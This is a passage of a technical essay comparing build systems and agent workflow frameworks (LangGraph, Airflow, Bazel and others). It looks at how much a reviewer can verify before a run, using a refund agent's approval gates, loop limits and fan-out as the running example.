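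With a monadic task, the substitute fails at the first decision because the code needs a value and has none. Mokhov and colleagues instead run such a task on real inputs and record its requests. For the formula in B1, the record contains C1 and B2 when C1 is 1, and C1 and A2 when C1 is 2. Each record covers only one run, so it can't establish what the task will request in other runs.

Excel recalculates cautiously when formulas use `IF` or `INDIRECT`. When a cell changes, Excel recalculates every formula that refers to it, even if the reference is only in the unused branch of an `IF`. It always recalculates formulas with `INDIRECT`, since they might depend on any cell. The extra work is harmless, but missing a cell that needed recalculating would leave a wrong number in the sheet.

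Unneeded work can do harm in an agent workflow. According to *Selective applicative functors*, the library guide on Hackage, an implementation *must* run the second part of a selective computation when the first part requires it and *may* skip it otherwise. An engine can therefore start both branches and discard one result. Haxl, a library that Facebook uses to write anti-abuse code, uses this freedom to fetch data for two conditions at once and stop early if one of them settles the answer. Reading an extra record does little harm, but if each branch makes a payment, running both pays the customer twice. A reviewer of a selective workflow should therefore ask whether the engine ever starts a branch before it has evaluated the condition.

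### Loops and unknown numbers of copies

The library also has a loop that repeats a check for as long as it succeeds. The loop is selective, since each round only chooses between stopping and going on. Its must-run list has one entry, but its may-run list is infinite because every round adds the check again. A limit of 20 rounds cuts the may-run list to 20 entries, so a step limit is necessary for a finite list in the theory, as it is in review.

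Run-time fan-out fits the three classes less well. In their talk, Mokhov and colleagues describe a blog program that fetches the identifiers of all posts and then the content of each post. A refund workflow that loads an order and pays each item works the same way. The code fixes the step to repeat, but data determines the number of copies, so the task is monadic. That puts it in the same class as a task that can request anything, though a reviewer would much prefer a task where only the number of copies is unknown.

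*Workflow Patterns* (van der Aalst, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2003) catalogues the control structures that business workflow products should support. It makes a finer division, based on when the number of copies of a step becomes known. If every refund needs signatures from exactly two managers, the number is in the template, where the reviewer can read it.

If the workflow makes one payment for each item on an order, the number of payments becomes known during the run, but before the first payment starts. The engine can therefore pause for a second review after it loads the order, and show the approver that it is about to make 17 payments totaling 612 dollars. The approver can then accept or refuse the whole set, which nobody could do when reviewing the template.

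The catalogue also has a pattern in which the number of copies is still unknown after the first ones have started. This happens if the customer can add items while the workflow is paying for others. An approver can't see the full set before any money moves, so the reviewer has to rely on a preset limit. In another pattern, the workflow starts copies without waiting for them to finish. The closing step could then mark a refund as settled while some payments are still in progress.

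### When the graph of a real build is complete

Build tools differ in how much they leave to the run, and many of them have added ways to leave more. The table orders some of them roughly by how much a reviewer can read in advance:

| Tool | What a reviewer can read before the build | When the graph is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Make, plain makefile | Every rule and its dependencies | Once Make has read the makefile |
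| Bazel, ordinary user-written rules | Every command with its inputs and outputs | At the end of the analysis phase |
| Ninja with dyndep files | Every command, but not the whole order | Once Ninja has loaded the last dyndep file |
| Bazel with `map_directory` | The tools, the directories and the function that creates commands | Once that function has processed the last directory listing |
| Buck2 with `dynamic_output` | The promised outputs and the function that produces them | Once the last such function has run |
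| Snakemake with checkpoints | The rules, and the jobs that don't depend on a checkpoint | Once the last checkpoint has finished and Snakemake has updated the graph |
| Shake | The rules, as program code | Once the last rule has made its last request |

Make can be less static than its row suggests. Mitchell (2014), who wrote Shake, points to two features that extend it. A makefile can use `$(shell cat list.txt)` to insert a file's contents before Make works out the dependencies, and it can include rules that the build itself produces. Obtaining the graph may therefore involve running commands, so a reviewer should check what those commands do before asking for the graph.

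Such exceptions are common. The blogger jyn, in *what is a build system, anyway?*, counts very few build systems as purely applicative. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) name Dune, a build system for the language OCaml, as an example of the selective class. But Dune's *Rule Generation* describes a rule that goes beyond that class by running a command and turning its output into the dependencies of a later action. The package manager Nix has an experimental feature for the same purpose, dynamic derivations, which *Nix* (2026) classes as monadic.

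#### Ninja: fixed commands, open order

Ninja's *dyndep* files let it determine part of the build order during a run, while the list of commands stays fixed. For example, a Fortran project may have two source files, one of which uses a module that the other provides. The build file lists the commands to compile both, but not which must run first. A scanning step reads the sources and writes this dependency to a dyndep file, which Ninja loads before compiling either one.

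The file may add inputs and outputs to existing build statements, but it can't add statements. This helps a reviewer because an added dependency can make a step wait longer but can't let it start earlier. If approval comes before payment in the original graph, it still does after Ninja loads the file. The reviewer also has to check that they are reading the right graph, because if the main build file is itself the output of a build statement and is out of date, Ninja rebuilds and reloads it before doing anything else.

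#### Bazel: fixed boundaries, open number

Bazel, a build tool from Google, has a separate analysis phase before execution, in which user-written rules register *actions*, meaning commands with their inputs and outputs. According to *Static Action Graph*, part of a Bazel guide by the consultancy VirtusLab, the usual advice for a dependency that only appears during execution is to expose it earlier. In 2018, user-written rules could not create dependencies during the build. Bazel 9 has an experimental exception, `map_directory`.

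A Bazel rule that uses `ctx.actions.map_directory()` declares its input directories, output directories and tools during analysis, and names a function. If a generator then writes alpha.pb, beta.pb and gamma.pb to an input directory, Bazel calls the function after the directory exists, and the function registers an action for each file. VirtusLab's *Dynamic Actions with ctx.actions.map_directory()* explains that the function can see the files' names but can't read their contents, and that the actions can write only to the declared output directories. This matches the workflow pattern in which the system determines the number of copies before the first one starts.

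VirtusLab illustrates this with mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them. One tool lists the possible changes, one per file. For each file, the function registers one action that makes the change and another that tests the result. The test takes the changed program as its input, so it can't run until the change has been made.

A refund workflow could use the same structure, with an approval and a payment for each item. A reviewer who reads the function once can establish that every payment waits for its own approval, however many items the order has. Limiting the number of payments requires extra code, because none of the documented settings of `map_directory` caps the number of actions.

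#### Buck2, Snakemake and Shake: open commands

Buck2, Meta's build tool, lets a function read the contents of a file that the build has just produced. In the Erlang example in Buck2's *Dynamic Dependencies*, the function reads which other modules a source file needs and then registers the command that compiles that file. The function must produce every output that the rule declared during analysis, but it may also create others. A reviewer therefore knows what the build will deliver, but not which commands will produce it. Similarly, a reviewer of a refund run would know that it will end with a closing record, but not which payments will come before it.

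Snakemake, a workflow system popular in the life sciences, lets a developer mark a rule as a *checkpoint*. This suits a step that sorts samples into groups when the number of groups isn't known beforehand. When the step finishes, Snakemake recomputes the graph and adds the jobs that depend on the result. It then continues without pausing for approval, so a team that wants to review the new jobs has to stop the run there.

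In Shake, any rule can request further files at any point. Mokhov and colleagues give the example of a rule that packs a release archive. The rule requests release.txt, reads the list of files in it, requests each of those files and packs them. If a developer adds a README to the documents in the release, the next build includes it without any change to the rule. Shake stores the graph of the previous build. A reviewer can use that graph as a forecast of the next build, but in this example it would lack the README.

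When a Shake task requests something that isn't ready, Shake suspends the task and later continues from the same point. Excel instead aborts the calculation and restarts it later. For a spreadsheet formula, the difference affects only speed. But a refund step that sends money and then requests another value could send the money again if it is restarted.

A build system can work with even less information. The one in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) receives a stream of commands, with no advance information about which will come next. The same is true of an engine that runs an agent when the model picks each tool call after seeing the previous result. A reviewer then has no graph to read before the run, but can still limit the available tools, their permissions and the number of calls.

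### Visible steps and safe steps

The classification describes which steps a reviewer can see before the run, not whether they are safe. If a bug made `check` ignore the approval and always return "yes", the may-run and must-run sets of the applicative `clearance` would not change. Buck2's *build rule* describes rules that can run arbitrary shell scripts, yet each is a single visible node in an acyclic graph.

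The theory also relies on Mokhov and colleagues' definition of a correct build result, in which the inputs are unchanged and recomputing any other value gives the same value. This makes sense for a compiler, but a language model asked to draft the same refund twice may produce two different amounts. They acknowledge that the definition needs adjusting for tasks whose results vary. A reviewer can use their account of dependencies for an agent workflow, but not their definition of correctness.

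Finally, a task in their model gets its data only through `fetch`, so the list of requests is complete. An ordinary build command can open any file the operating system allows. Coetzee and Bhaskar (2012), in *A model and framework for reliable build systems*, point out that popular build systems rely on developers to declare dependencies correctly, and that mistakes can cause invalid outputs and results that vary from run to run. Static analysis can't fully check these declarations because it can't reason about tasks that compute their inputs or outputs during the build (*Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds*, 2020). The drafting agent with a payment tool is a similar case. A reviewer can rely on the declared graph only if the engine blocks everything a step has not declared, for example by withholding the payment credential from the drafting step.

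## What the documentation of agent frameworks shows about branches and loops

Build tools have little use for cycles, because if two files depend on each other, neither can be built first. An agent usually needs a cycle, because the model needs the result of one tool call to choose the next. LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, originally described the framework's main use as adding cycles and directed developers who only wanted a DAG to another of its products.

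### One run of a refund agent

Suppose a company builds a refund agent in LangGraph with two nodes. The `model` node sends the conversation to a language model. The `tools` node runs the tool calls in the model's reply. It has three tools, which look up an order, send a person an approval request, and pay the refund.

According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, nodes are ordinary functions that share a *state*, a set of named values. A node reads the state, does its work and returns an update. By default the update replaces the old value, but the developer can attach a *reducer*, a function that combines the old value with the new one. The refund agent keeps its conversation in the state, with a reducer that appends each new message.

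The engine works in rounds called *super-steps*, an idea from Pregel, Google's system for computing on very large graphs. In each super-step it runs every active node, in parallel if there are several. A node becomes active when it receives input on an incoming edge. The run ends when no node is active and no input is on its way to a node.

A conditional edge leaves `model`. Once that node has run, LangGraph calls a *routing function*, which reads the state and returns the name of the next node. Here it returns `tools` if the last message contains a tool call, and `END` otherwise. A fixed edge leads from `tools` back to `model` and closes the loop. A customer who wants 30 dollars back for a broken lamp might set off this run:

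| Super-step | Node | What it adds to the state | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `model` | A request to look up the order | The routing function returns `tools` |
| 2 | `tools` | The order: one lamp, 30 dollars | The fixed edge leads to `model` |
| 3 | `model` | A request to pay 30 dollars | The routing function returns `tools` |
| 4 | `tools` | A payment confirmation | The fixed edge leads to `model` |
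| 5 | `model` | A reply to the customer | The routing function returns `END` |

A run with *n* rounds of tools takes 2*n* + 1 super-steps. The routing function is a few lines of ordinary code and always returns the same result for the same state. But the state contains the model's last message, so in practice the model's output determines how long the loop continues. In this run, the model also made a payment without asking for approval. The graph permits this because approval is only one of the tools the model may call.

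### When two arrows lead to the same step

In a build system, a step with two incoming arrows waits for both. In LangGraph, one is enough to activate it. Consider a workflow in which the drafting step starts a fraud check and, in parallel, a step that writes a summary for the approver:

draft → fraud check → pay

draft → summary → approve → pay

The fraud check activates the payment step while the approver is still reading. If the approver then agrees, the other arrow activates payment again, and the customer gets the money twice.

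To prevent this, the developer can add a single edge that lists both sources. *langgraph api 流程总结*, a walkthrough of LangGraph's source code, shows that the engine then creates a barrier, which triggers the payment step only after every listed source has finished. Searching the graph with the gate removed still finds the path through the fraud check in both versions. That path is a false alarm in the version with the barrier, but both versions have the same arrows, so the reviewer has to read the code to tell which version it is.

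### Where the drawing shows too much or too little

LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* includes drawing the graph to review its structure and debug its routing. The drawing's reliability depends on how the developer wrote the routing.

LangGraph can take the possible destinations of a conditional edge from a return-type hint on the routing function or from a *path map*, a table that translates the function's outputs into node names. According to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*, if the developer supplies neither, the drawing shows the edge as possibly leading to any node. In the five-step refund workflow, this over-approximation would add an arrow from the draft to payment and cause a false alarm, but it would not hide a real path.

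A path map also restricts the run. In the code reproduced in *langgraph api 流程总结*, the engine looks in the map for each value the routing function returns, and a missing value causes an error. In *KeyError*, a post on LangChain's forum, bharatipatil2308 reported such a crash after a routing function returned `END`. The short program in the post has an empty map, which the code treats as no map, and another user found that the program seemed to work. The crash therefore probably came from a fuller version of the program, but the error message shows the lookup failing. Destinations that the routing function wraps in `Send`, LangGraph's construct for run-time fan-out, bypass the map. If the map lists only approval and the routing function returns a `Send` to payment, the run goes to payment along a path missing from the drawing.

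LangChain's reference mentions return-type hints only when describing how the graph is drawn. A developer who wants a hint to stop runs from reaching payment should either add a path map or test the hint by making the routing function return a node the hint doesn't list and checking that the run fails.

Drawings are less reliable when a node chooses its own successor. A node can return a `Command`, which combines an update to the state with the name of the next node. LangGraph then has no edge to draw unless the developer declares the destinations in the node's return type or in the `destinations` setting. Isuru, in *Visualizing graph when using Command object without edges*, described a workflow that ran well but was drawn as unconnected nodes. FlyingCarlos, in *ToolNode returns Command.goto cause wrong graph in studio*, had a similar problem with a `Command` inside a tool. In both threads,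 other users suggested declaring the destinations.

The JavaScript version of LangGraph reports an error if it can't find any edge into a node, as LangChain's *UNREACHABLE NODE* explains. This check catches a node that looks cut off, but not a missing edge into a node that has another one. In the refund workflow, payment already has an edge from approval, so the check would miss an undeclared shortcut from the draft to payment.

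Declaring the destinations improves the drawing but does not restrict the run. LangChain's *add_node* includes a warning that `destinations` has no effect on execution. In the source code, the engine follows the name in a `Command` without comparing it to the return type, and Python itself ignores such annotations during a run. A developer could therefore write this drafting step:

```python
def draft(state) -> Command[Literal["approve"]]:
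    if state["amount"] < 50:
        return Command(goto="pay")
    return Command(goto="approve")
```

The drawing leads from the draft to approval and then to payment, so the gate-coverage check passes. A 49-dollar refund still goes straight from the draft to payment. A separate type checker may catch a mismatch this obvious, but it can't catch every destination that the program computes from data. Because the drawing omits a path that runs can take, it can't be used to prove gate coverage.

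| How the developer routes | What the drawing shows | Where the run can go |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edge | One arrow | Along that arrow |
| Conditional edge, no hint or path map | Arrows to every node | To any node the function names |
| Conditional edge with a path map | Arrows to the listed nodes | To the listed nodes, `Send` aside |
| `Command`, destinations undeclared | No arrow | To any node it names |
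| `Command`, destinations declared | Arrows to the declared nodes | To any node it names |

A reviewer can make the graph safe to search by finding every `Command` and `Send` in the code, including those in tools, and adding arrows from the node where each one originates to every node in the graph. If the graph is a step in a larger graph, a `Command` can also jump to a node of the larger one. LangChain recommends conditional edges wherever a step only has to choose a route. For a route to payment, a conditional edge with a path map is also better for review, because the engine enforces the map as long as the routing function doesn't use `Send`.

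A `Command` adds a route without cancelling the node's fixed edges. In a forum thread, *Tool function return Command with goto variable cause parallel running*, a tool's `Command` sent the run to one step while a fixed edge sent it to another, and both steps ran in parallel. The same could happen to the refund workflow if the drafting node has a fixed edge to approval and the developer adds a `Command` that sends small refunds to payment. Small refunds would then go to both steps, and payment would start without waiting for approval.

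Even an accurate drawing covers only one version of the graph. When a paused run resumes, for instance after an approver answers, LangGraph combines the saved state with the program's current compiled graph. A refund that starts on Friday under the reviewed graph can therefore finish on Monday under a different one. A team that changes the graph has to either review the change for paused runs too or let those runs finish on the old version first.

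### What the recursion limit stops

Only the step limit stops a loop that has no exit, such as the one in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, where two nodes each have a fixed edge to the other. LangGraph calls this limit the *recursion limit*, although it counts super-steps.

LangGraph's default recursion limit has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4, and was 10,000 from version 1.0.6 to version 1.1.3. Many tutorials still give the old default of 25, as do parts of the reference for LangChain, a library that LangGraph builds on. LangChain's *recursion_limit* entry gives 25 as the default for LangChain itself, and its *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* entry describes 25 as LangGraph's default. A reviewer should check which version of LangGraph the company has installed.

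The refund agent can complete 12 rounds of tool calls and write a final answer with a limit of 25, or complete 5,003 rounds and an answer with a limit of 10,007. At $0.01 per model call and $0.05 per tool call, with one tool call per round, the maximum cost of a run rises from $0.73 to $300.19. It is higher if the price of a model call grows with the length of the conversation. The current default will eventually stop an endless loop, but a team that wants to control spending has to set a lower limit.

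That limit is separate from the graph. A developer can set it in an environment variable, and the program that starts a run can pass a different value. In the forum thread *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error “Recursion limit of 25 reached*, a developer had set 100 in the agent's code, but runs stopped at 25. Another user suspected that the calling software had overwritten the value, though the developer found no sign of this in that software's code. A caller could also replace a low limit with a high one, so a reviewer who relies on a specific limit has to check the program that starts the runs.

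The recursion limit effectively bounds the number of rounds, because no model output can raise it, but it does not bound the number of tool calls. If one model message contains ten payment calls, the `tools` node can make all ten in a single super-step. Nodes that run in parallel also share a super-step, however many there are.

When a run exceeds the limit, LangGraph raises an error that the calling program can catch. In an example from LangChain, two nodes take turns under a limit of four, and each runs twice before the error appears. The error does not undo the earlier steps. If the refund agent has paid for eight items when it reaches the limit, those payments stand, and the caller gets an error message instead of a reply that lists them. If the caller then restarts the run from the beginning, the agent may pay for the same items again.

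An error is still better than the rule in Liu's calculus, where an exhausted loop returns its unfinished result in the same form as a finished one. A node can also read how many super-steps remain, so a developer can have it hand the case to a person before the run fails.

Side effects can also repeat when a run resumes after a pause. LangGraph can save checkpoints between super-steps, but not within a node. Suppose a payment node pays for the first item and then pauses to ask a person about the second. When the person answers, LangGraph runs the node again from its first line, so the node pays for the first item again. LangChain advises developers to make such repeats harmless, for example with idempotency keys. Developers can also wrap the payment in a *task*, a unit inside a node whose result LangGraph stores once it finishes and reuses when the node runs again.

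A developer can set a time limit on a node to handle calls that never return. The limit applies to each attempt separately. LangChain supports time limits only for nodes written as asynchronous functions, since it can't safely cancel the others.

### How much to put in one node

A reviewer can confirm in a minute that both nodes in the refund agent's graph are reachable and that the graph has an exit. But an agent that answers questions about the weather could have the same graph. Approval and payment both happen inside `tools`, so the gate-coverage check has no approval node to remove and no payment node to search for.

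The developer can redraw the graph with one node per tool, each of which leads back to the model:

model → lookup → model

model → approve → model

model → pay → model

The reviewer can now see which tools exist, and a path map makes the engine reject any other name the routing function returns. The developer can give the payment node its own retry setting and time limit. But the model can still call the tools in any order, so over 20 rounds the graph allows the same 3²⁰ sequences as before. The gate-coverage check now fails and reports the path from the model directly to payment, which the agent could always take but the reviewer could not see before.

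To close it, the developer removes the arrow from the model to payment and lets only an approval lead there:

model → approve → pay → model

A refusal leads from `approve` back to the model. Removing the "approved" arrow leaves no path to payment, so the stricter version of the gate check passes. The search for fresh approval also finds no violation, because every return to payment goes through `approve` again. The model's output still determines how many orders are looked up and when the run reaches `approve`.

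| Reviewer's question | Model and tools | One node per tool | Payment only after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools can run? | The graph doesn't show this | Lookup, approval, payment | Lookup, approval, payment |
| Can payment come before approval? | The graph doesn't show this | Yes | No |
| How many payments fit into 25 super-steps? | No fixed number | 12 | 8 |

The numbers in the last row assume that the payment node makes one payment each time it runs and that the routing function returns one destination at a time. The second assumption needs checking, because one model message can contain several tool calls. If the routing function returns several node names, LangGraph runs those nodes in parallel, so in the version with one node per tool, approval and payment could start in the same super-step. Under the current default limit, even the version with the gate allows 3,335 payments,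 so a company that wants no more than ten per order still needs its own counter.

LangChain suggests dividing a graph into nodes according to what should happen after a failure. A node is the unit that LangGraph checkpoints and retries, and the place where the graph can branch, so a fixed chain of parsing and retrieval can be a single node. The advice also favours putting payment in a separate node from the other tools, because if one node pays and then looks up an order, and the lookup fails, retrying the node repeats the payment.

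A sensible rule for review is to give a tool its own node whenever a policy covers it. The refund policy covers approval and payment but not lookups, so an agent with forty read-only tools can keep them all in one node. Forty separate nodes would make the drawing hard to read, and the reviewer would learn little from it. However the tools are divided, the payment node is a real boundary only if no other node can access the payment service.

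### Pydantic, Google's ADK and Strands

In Pydantic's graph library for Python, each node is a class whose `run` method returns the next node, and the method's declared return type lists the possible successors. According to Pydantic's *Graphs*, the library uses these types to draw the graph and enforces them during the run. A drafting step that declares approval as its only successor should therefore cause an error if it returns payment, whereas LangGraph would follow the equivalent `Command`.

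The program that runs a Pydantic graph can start from any node, and has to specify which one. It can also advance the run by hand and pass in a different node from the one the last step returned. Either option lets the program go straight to payment, even though every arrow into payment comes from approval. A reviewer has to start the search from the node that the calling program uses, and check that the program doesn't skip any nodes.

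In one of Pydantic's examples, one model writes a welcome email and another criticises it, in a loop that ends only when the second model approves the email. The example sets no limit on the number of drafts.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a built-in loop agent. The developer puts the repeated steps inside this agent, rather than drawing an arrow back to an earlier step, and can set a maximum number of rounds. A reviewer can then find the limit next to the loop it governs. LangGraph's limit covers the whole run, so it can't cap redrafting at three rounds and lookups at twenty. When one ADK loop contains another, the reviewer has to multiply their limits to get the maximum total rounds of the inner loop.

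Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon, lets developers set a maximum number of node executions for a graph, and each parallel node counts towards it. In the TypeScript version, both this maximum and the time limit for the whole graph are infinite by default. Strands Agents' *Graph Multi-Agent Pattern* documents a single warning when a developer sets neither. Even a low maximum may allow a great deal of work, because a node is often a whole agent with its own loop of tool calls. The time limit doesn't extend to graphs nested inside the main one, and a tool that ignores the signal to stop can run past the deadline.

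The Python and TypeScript versions of Strands have different defaults for whether a step with two incoming edges waits for both earlier steps. In an example from the Python documentation, one step has to wait for three others, so each of its three incoming edges has a condition that checks that all three have finished. When a workflow moves from one language to the other, a reviewer has to check every such join again, even if the graph looks the same.

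Conditions on edges can also contain mistakes. In another example from Strands Agents, an analysis agent is meant to start only if the research before it succeeded. The condition checks whether the research agent's answer contains "successful", so the analysis would also start if the answer described the research as "unsuccessful". The arrow from research to analysis is correct, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by reading the condition.

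## What Airflow's task mapping shows about fan-out decided by data

Apache Airflow, the scheduler whose graphs specify order, retries and time limits, rejects any graph with a cycle. To run a step once per item, Airflow makes a copy of the step for each one instead of looping back to it.

By default, an Airflow task waits until every task with an arrow into it has succeeded, so a cycle could never start. If payment had an arrow back to drafting, each would wait for the other. LangGraph avoids this deadlock because one incoming arrow is enough to activate a node.

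Airflow would also have no place to record a second round. Its version 2 code identifies each task in a run by workflow, task name, run and a number called the *map index*. A second pass through the payment step would have the same four values as the first. Copies made by fan-out have different map indexes, so each gets its own record.

The ban on cycles applies only to dependencies between tasks in the same graph, so a task can still run an agent that loops or start another run of the same workflow.

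### One copy per file

An Airflow workflow is a Python file that Airflow regularly executes, or *parses*, to obtain the graph. An ordinary `for` loop in the file can create three similar tasks, and a reviewer will see all three before the run. If the loop instead lists the files in a storage bucket, the graph has one task for each file that was there at the last parse. Someone has to run the code that reads the bucket to obtain that graph, as with a makefile that calls the shell.

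Version 2.3, released in 2022, introduced *dynamic task mapping*, which postpones the copying until the run. Apache Airflow's *Dynamic Task Mapping* gives an example that counts the lines in every file delivered to a bucket, however many arrive. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```python
files = S3ListOperator(task_id="get_input", bucket="example-bucket")

counts = count_lines.partial(
    aws_conn_id="aws_default", bucket=files.bucket
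).expand(filename=files.output)

total(lines=counts)
```

`get_input` lists the files. `expand()` requests one copy of `count_lines` for each name in the list, and `partial()` sets the arguments that are the same for every copy. `total` adds up the results.

Suppose the bucket contains three files. `get_input` returns their names, and Airflow stores the list. Right before `count_lines` is due to run, the scheduler creates three copies of the task, with map indexes 0, 1 and 2. Each copy receives one file name, plus the connection and the bucket. `total` waits for all three and receives their results as a single sequence.

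| Files | Template | Realized graph | Tasks that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_input` → `count_lines` → `total` | `get_input` alone | 1 |
| 3 | the same | `get_input` → 3 copies of `count_lines` → `total` | 5 |
| 1,000 | the same | `get_input` → 1,000 copies of `count_lines` → `total` | 1,002 |

The template has a single node for the mapped task even when the file contains the list. One of Apache Airflow's tests builds a graph with a starting task, a task mapped over three letters and a finishing task, and checks that it has only three tasks at parse time. According to Astronomer, which sells hosted Airflow, the interface marks a mapped task with square brackets and fills in the number of copies for each run. A reviewer can tell from the drawing that a step will be copied, but not how many times.

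The number becomes known before the first copy starts, so an approval step between loading the order and paying can cover the whole list.

If every item needs its own approval, the developer can put approval and payment in a *task group* and map the group. Each payment then depends only on the approval in its own copy of the group, so it can start while other items are still waiting for approval. Airflow doesn't allow mapping inside a mapped group, so these fan-outs can't nest and multiply the number of tasks.

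#### When the list is empty

In the table's first row, `total` doesn't run. If the list is empty, Airflow marks the mapped task as skipped and, by default, also skips the tasks after it. For an order with nothing left to refund, Airflow would skip both payment and closing, and the case would stay open although no task had failed.

The developer can change this with a *trigger rule*, which specifies what outcomes of earlier tasks allow a task to start. In an example from Apache Airflow, a workflow scans for damaged records and repairs each one. Its summary task uses the rule `NONE_FAILED`, which accepts skipped predecessors, so it still runs and reports that there was nothing to repair. Airflow rejects the rule `ALWAYS` at parse time for a task mapped over another task's output, because `ALWAYS` would let the task start at once, before the list exists.

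### What the data can put into each copy

Each copy's arguments, like the number of copies, can be decided at run time. `expand_kwargs()` lets an earlier task supply several arguments for each copy. One of Airflow's examples uses it to choose each file's destination bucket from the file's extension, so the copies do different things even though the graph has no branch.

Airflow also lets a developer map a shell task over a list of commands. If an earlier task produces those commands, a reviewer knows almost nothing except that a shell will run. How much a reviewer learns from the kind of step therefore depends on which arguments the developer fixed with `partial()`. For a payment, the developer should fix the source account this way, and perhaps the currency.

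Airflow's `map()` method can also change arguments between tasks by applying a Python function to each item before the copies receive it. This function runs as part of the mapped task and doesn't appear in the graph. If a developer uses it to add a 6-dollar shipping fee after approval, the approver sees 20 dollars but the payment step receives 26.

#### Mapping over two lists

If a developer maps a task over two lists, Airflow combines every item of one with every item of the other. Three numbers in one list and two in the other give six copies. This is useful for testing combinations of settings, but it can be expensive in a refund workflow. Suppose an order has three refunds, of 20, 30 and 40 dollars, each for a different account:

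```python
pay.expand(amount=[20, 30, 40], account=["A", "B", "C"])
```

The developer probably intended three payments totaling 90 dollars. Airflow instead makes nine payments totaling 270 dollars, because it pays every amount to every account.

The `zip()` method pairs the lists instead, which the 2.3 edition of Apache Airflow's *Dynamic Task Mapping* still described as impossible. By default, `zip()` stops at the end of the shorter list, so if one account is missing, the run makes two payments and drops the third refund without raising an error. A single task that produces complete records, each with an amount and an account, avoids both mistakes. The graph looks the same in all three cases, so a reviewer has to read the call to tell them apart.

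### What the limits bound

When tasks return lists for mapping, Apache Airflow's version 2 code compares the length of each list separately with `max_map_length`, which is 1,024 by default. Airflow's documentation instead describes this setting as the maximum number of tasks that `expand()` can create. The number of copies is the product of the list lengths, according to Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.models.expandinput*, and the function that calculates it doesn't compare the result with any limit. If a task is mapped over two returned lists of 1,000 items each, both lists pass the check, and the run can have a million copies of that task.

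The check also ignores lists that come from mapped tasks, so a second task mapped over the output of those million copies would run a million times too, not 1,024. According to Astronomer, chaining mapped tasks can't increase the number of copies exponentially, because each copy leads to only one copy of the next task.

For a single list from an ordinary task, `max_map_length` is an effective bound, even if a model wrote the list. If the list has 1,025 items, the task that returned it fails, and Airflow makes no copies. This is a good time to fail because the run hasn't processed any items yet. However, the setting applies to the whole Airflow installation and isn't in the workflow file, so a company that wants at most ten payments per order has to check the length itself, in the task that produces the list.

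Other settings limit how many copies run at once. `max_active_tis_per_dag` limits the copies of a task across all current runs of the workflow, while `max_active_tis_per_dagrun` limits them within one run. With a limit of 16 per run, 1,000 payments need at least 63 batches, but all 1,000 still happen unless someone notices a problem and stops the run.

Limiting each run to one copy at a time can also help enforce a 500-dollar refund limit on an order. Each copy can then read an up-to-date total before it pays, although the payment step still has to contain that check. If all copies start together, each may find that the order has received no refunds so far, and their combined payments may exceed the limit.

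All these settings apply to copies of a task, but data can also start whole runs. Apache Airflow's *Release Notes* describe a version 3.3.0 feature that can turn one dataset update into several downstream runs, with a separate limit. To find the maximum number of payments per update, a reviewer has to multiply the maximum number of runs by the maximum number of copies in each.

### Branches and skipped steps

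A branch in Airflow is a task whose function returns the names of the tasks to follow. The function may return several names. In an example from Astronomer, it selects two tasks if a number is above 0.5 and a third task otherwise. A reviewer should therefore assume that any combination of the possible next tasks can run.

Airflow skips the destinations that the function doesn't name, and this interacts with the default trigger rule. Suppose large refunds go through approval and small ones go straight to payment:

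branch → approve → pay

branch → pay

For a small refund, Airflow skips the approval task. The default rule skips any task with a skipped predecessor, so Airflow also skips payment, and small refunds are never paid. The developer can fix this by giving payment the rule `NONE_FAILED`.

The fix can cause a worse fault later. Suppose someone inserts a step that logs each approval:

branch → approve → log → pay

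branch → pay

When an approver refuses, Airflow by default skips only the tasks directly after the approval, here the logging step. The payment step follows both the branch, which succeeded, and the logging step, which was skipped. Neither failed, so Airflow pays the refund the approver refused. Setting `ignore_downstream_trigger_rules` makes a refusal skip every later task as well. The graph looks the same with or without this setting, and it has no separate arrows for "approved" and "refused". For any step behind a gate, a reviewer therefore has to read the trigger rule and the refusal setting as well as the arrows.

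#### When a branch names the wrong task

A branching function can return a name that isn't one of its declared destinations. Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.standard.utils.skipmixin* first checks that the name exists anywhere in the workflow. It then collects the named task and every task after it, and skips those direct successors of the branch that are not in this collection. The outcome depends on where the named task is:

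| What the function returns | What happens |
|---|---|
| A direct successor | The run follows it and skips the others, except those that also come after it |
| A name not in the workflow | The branch task fails with an error |
| A later task that isn't a direct successor | The run skips every direct successor, unless it also comes after the named task |
| An earlier task | The run follows every direct successor |
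| `None` | The run skips every direct successor |

An Airflow run moves between tasks only along arrows in the graph, so a reviewer can trust the arrows to include every route. In LangGraph, an undeclared `Command` can send a run to a task that no arrow connects to the current one.

The row for an earlier task can mislead anyone used to loops. Suppose a branch chooses between a card payment and a bank transfer, and a developer makes it return the name of the drafting step when the draft looks wrong, hoping the run will go back to that step. Both payments come after drafting, so both are in the collection and Airflow skips neither. The customer then gets the money twice on the basis of a bad draft.

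### When a model picks the branch

Astronomer describes a workflow that runs one set of tasks for each email in a batch. A model assigns each email a priority, and an ordinary branching function uses it to choose the response. Astronomer advises developers to restrict the priorities the model can return, because an unrestricted model might return "urgent" where the code expects a fixed label. In Python, a function with no instruction for an unexpected label returns `None`. Apache Airflow then skips everything after the branch, so the urgent email would get no response.

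A newer component, `LLMBranchOperator`, lets the model choose the task directly. Apache Airflow's *Branch on an answer* explains that the component reads the names of the direct successors from the graph and accepts only those as answers. If the model returns any other name, validation fails and the component prompts it again. The developer can set the number of attempts. If the last attempt also fails, Pydantic AI, the library that makes the call, raises an error, so the task should fail without choosing a branch. The traps in the table above don't arise, because neither an earlier task nor a distant later one is a valid answer.

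The restriction ensures that the answer is a real destination, but it may still be the wrong one. The model picks the best fit even if no option fits well. Airflow therefore recommends adding an explicit destination for unclear cases. In a refund workflow, this could be a step that passes the case to a person. If the developer allows multiple answers, the model can select both payment methods.

A developer can require a person to approve the model's choice before Airflow skips anything. A reviewer should check what happens if nobody answers in time. By default the task fails, but a developer can set it to approve the choice instead, and the run then continues without anyone having looked at it.

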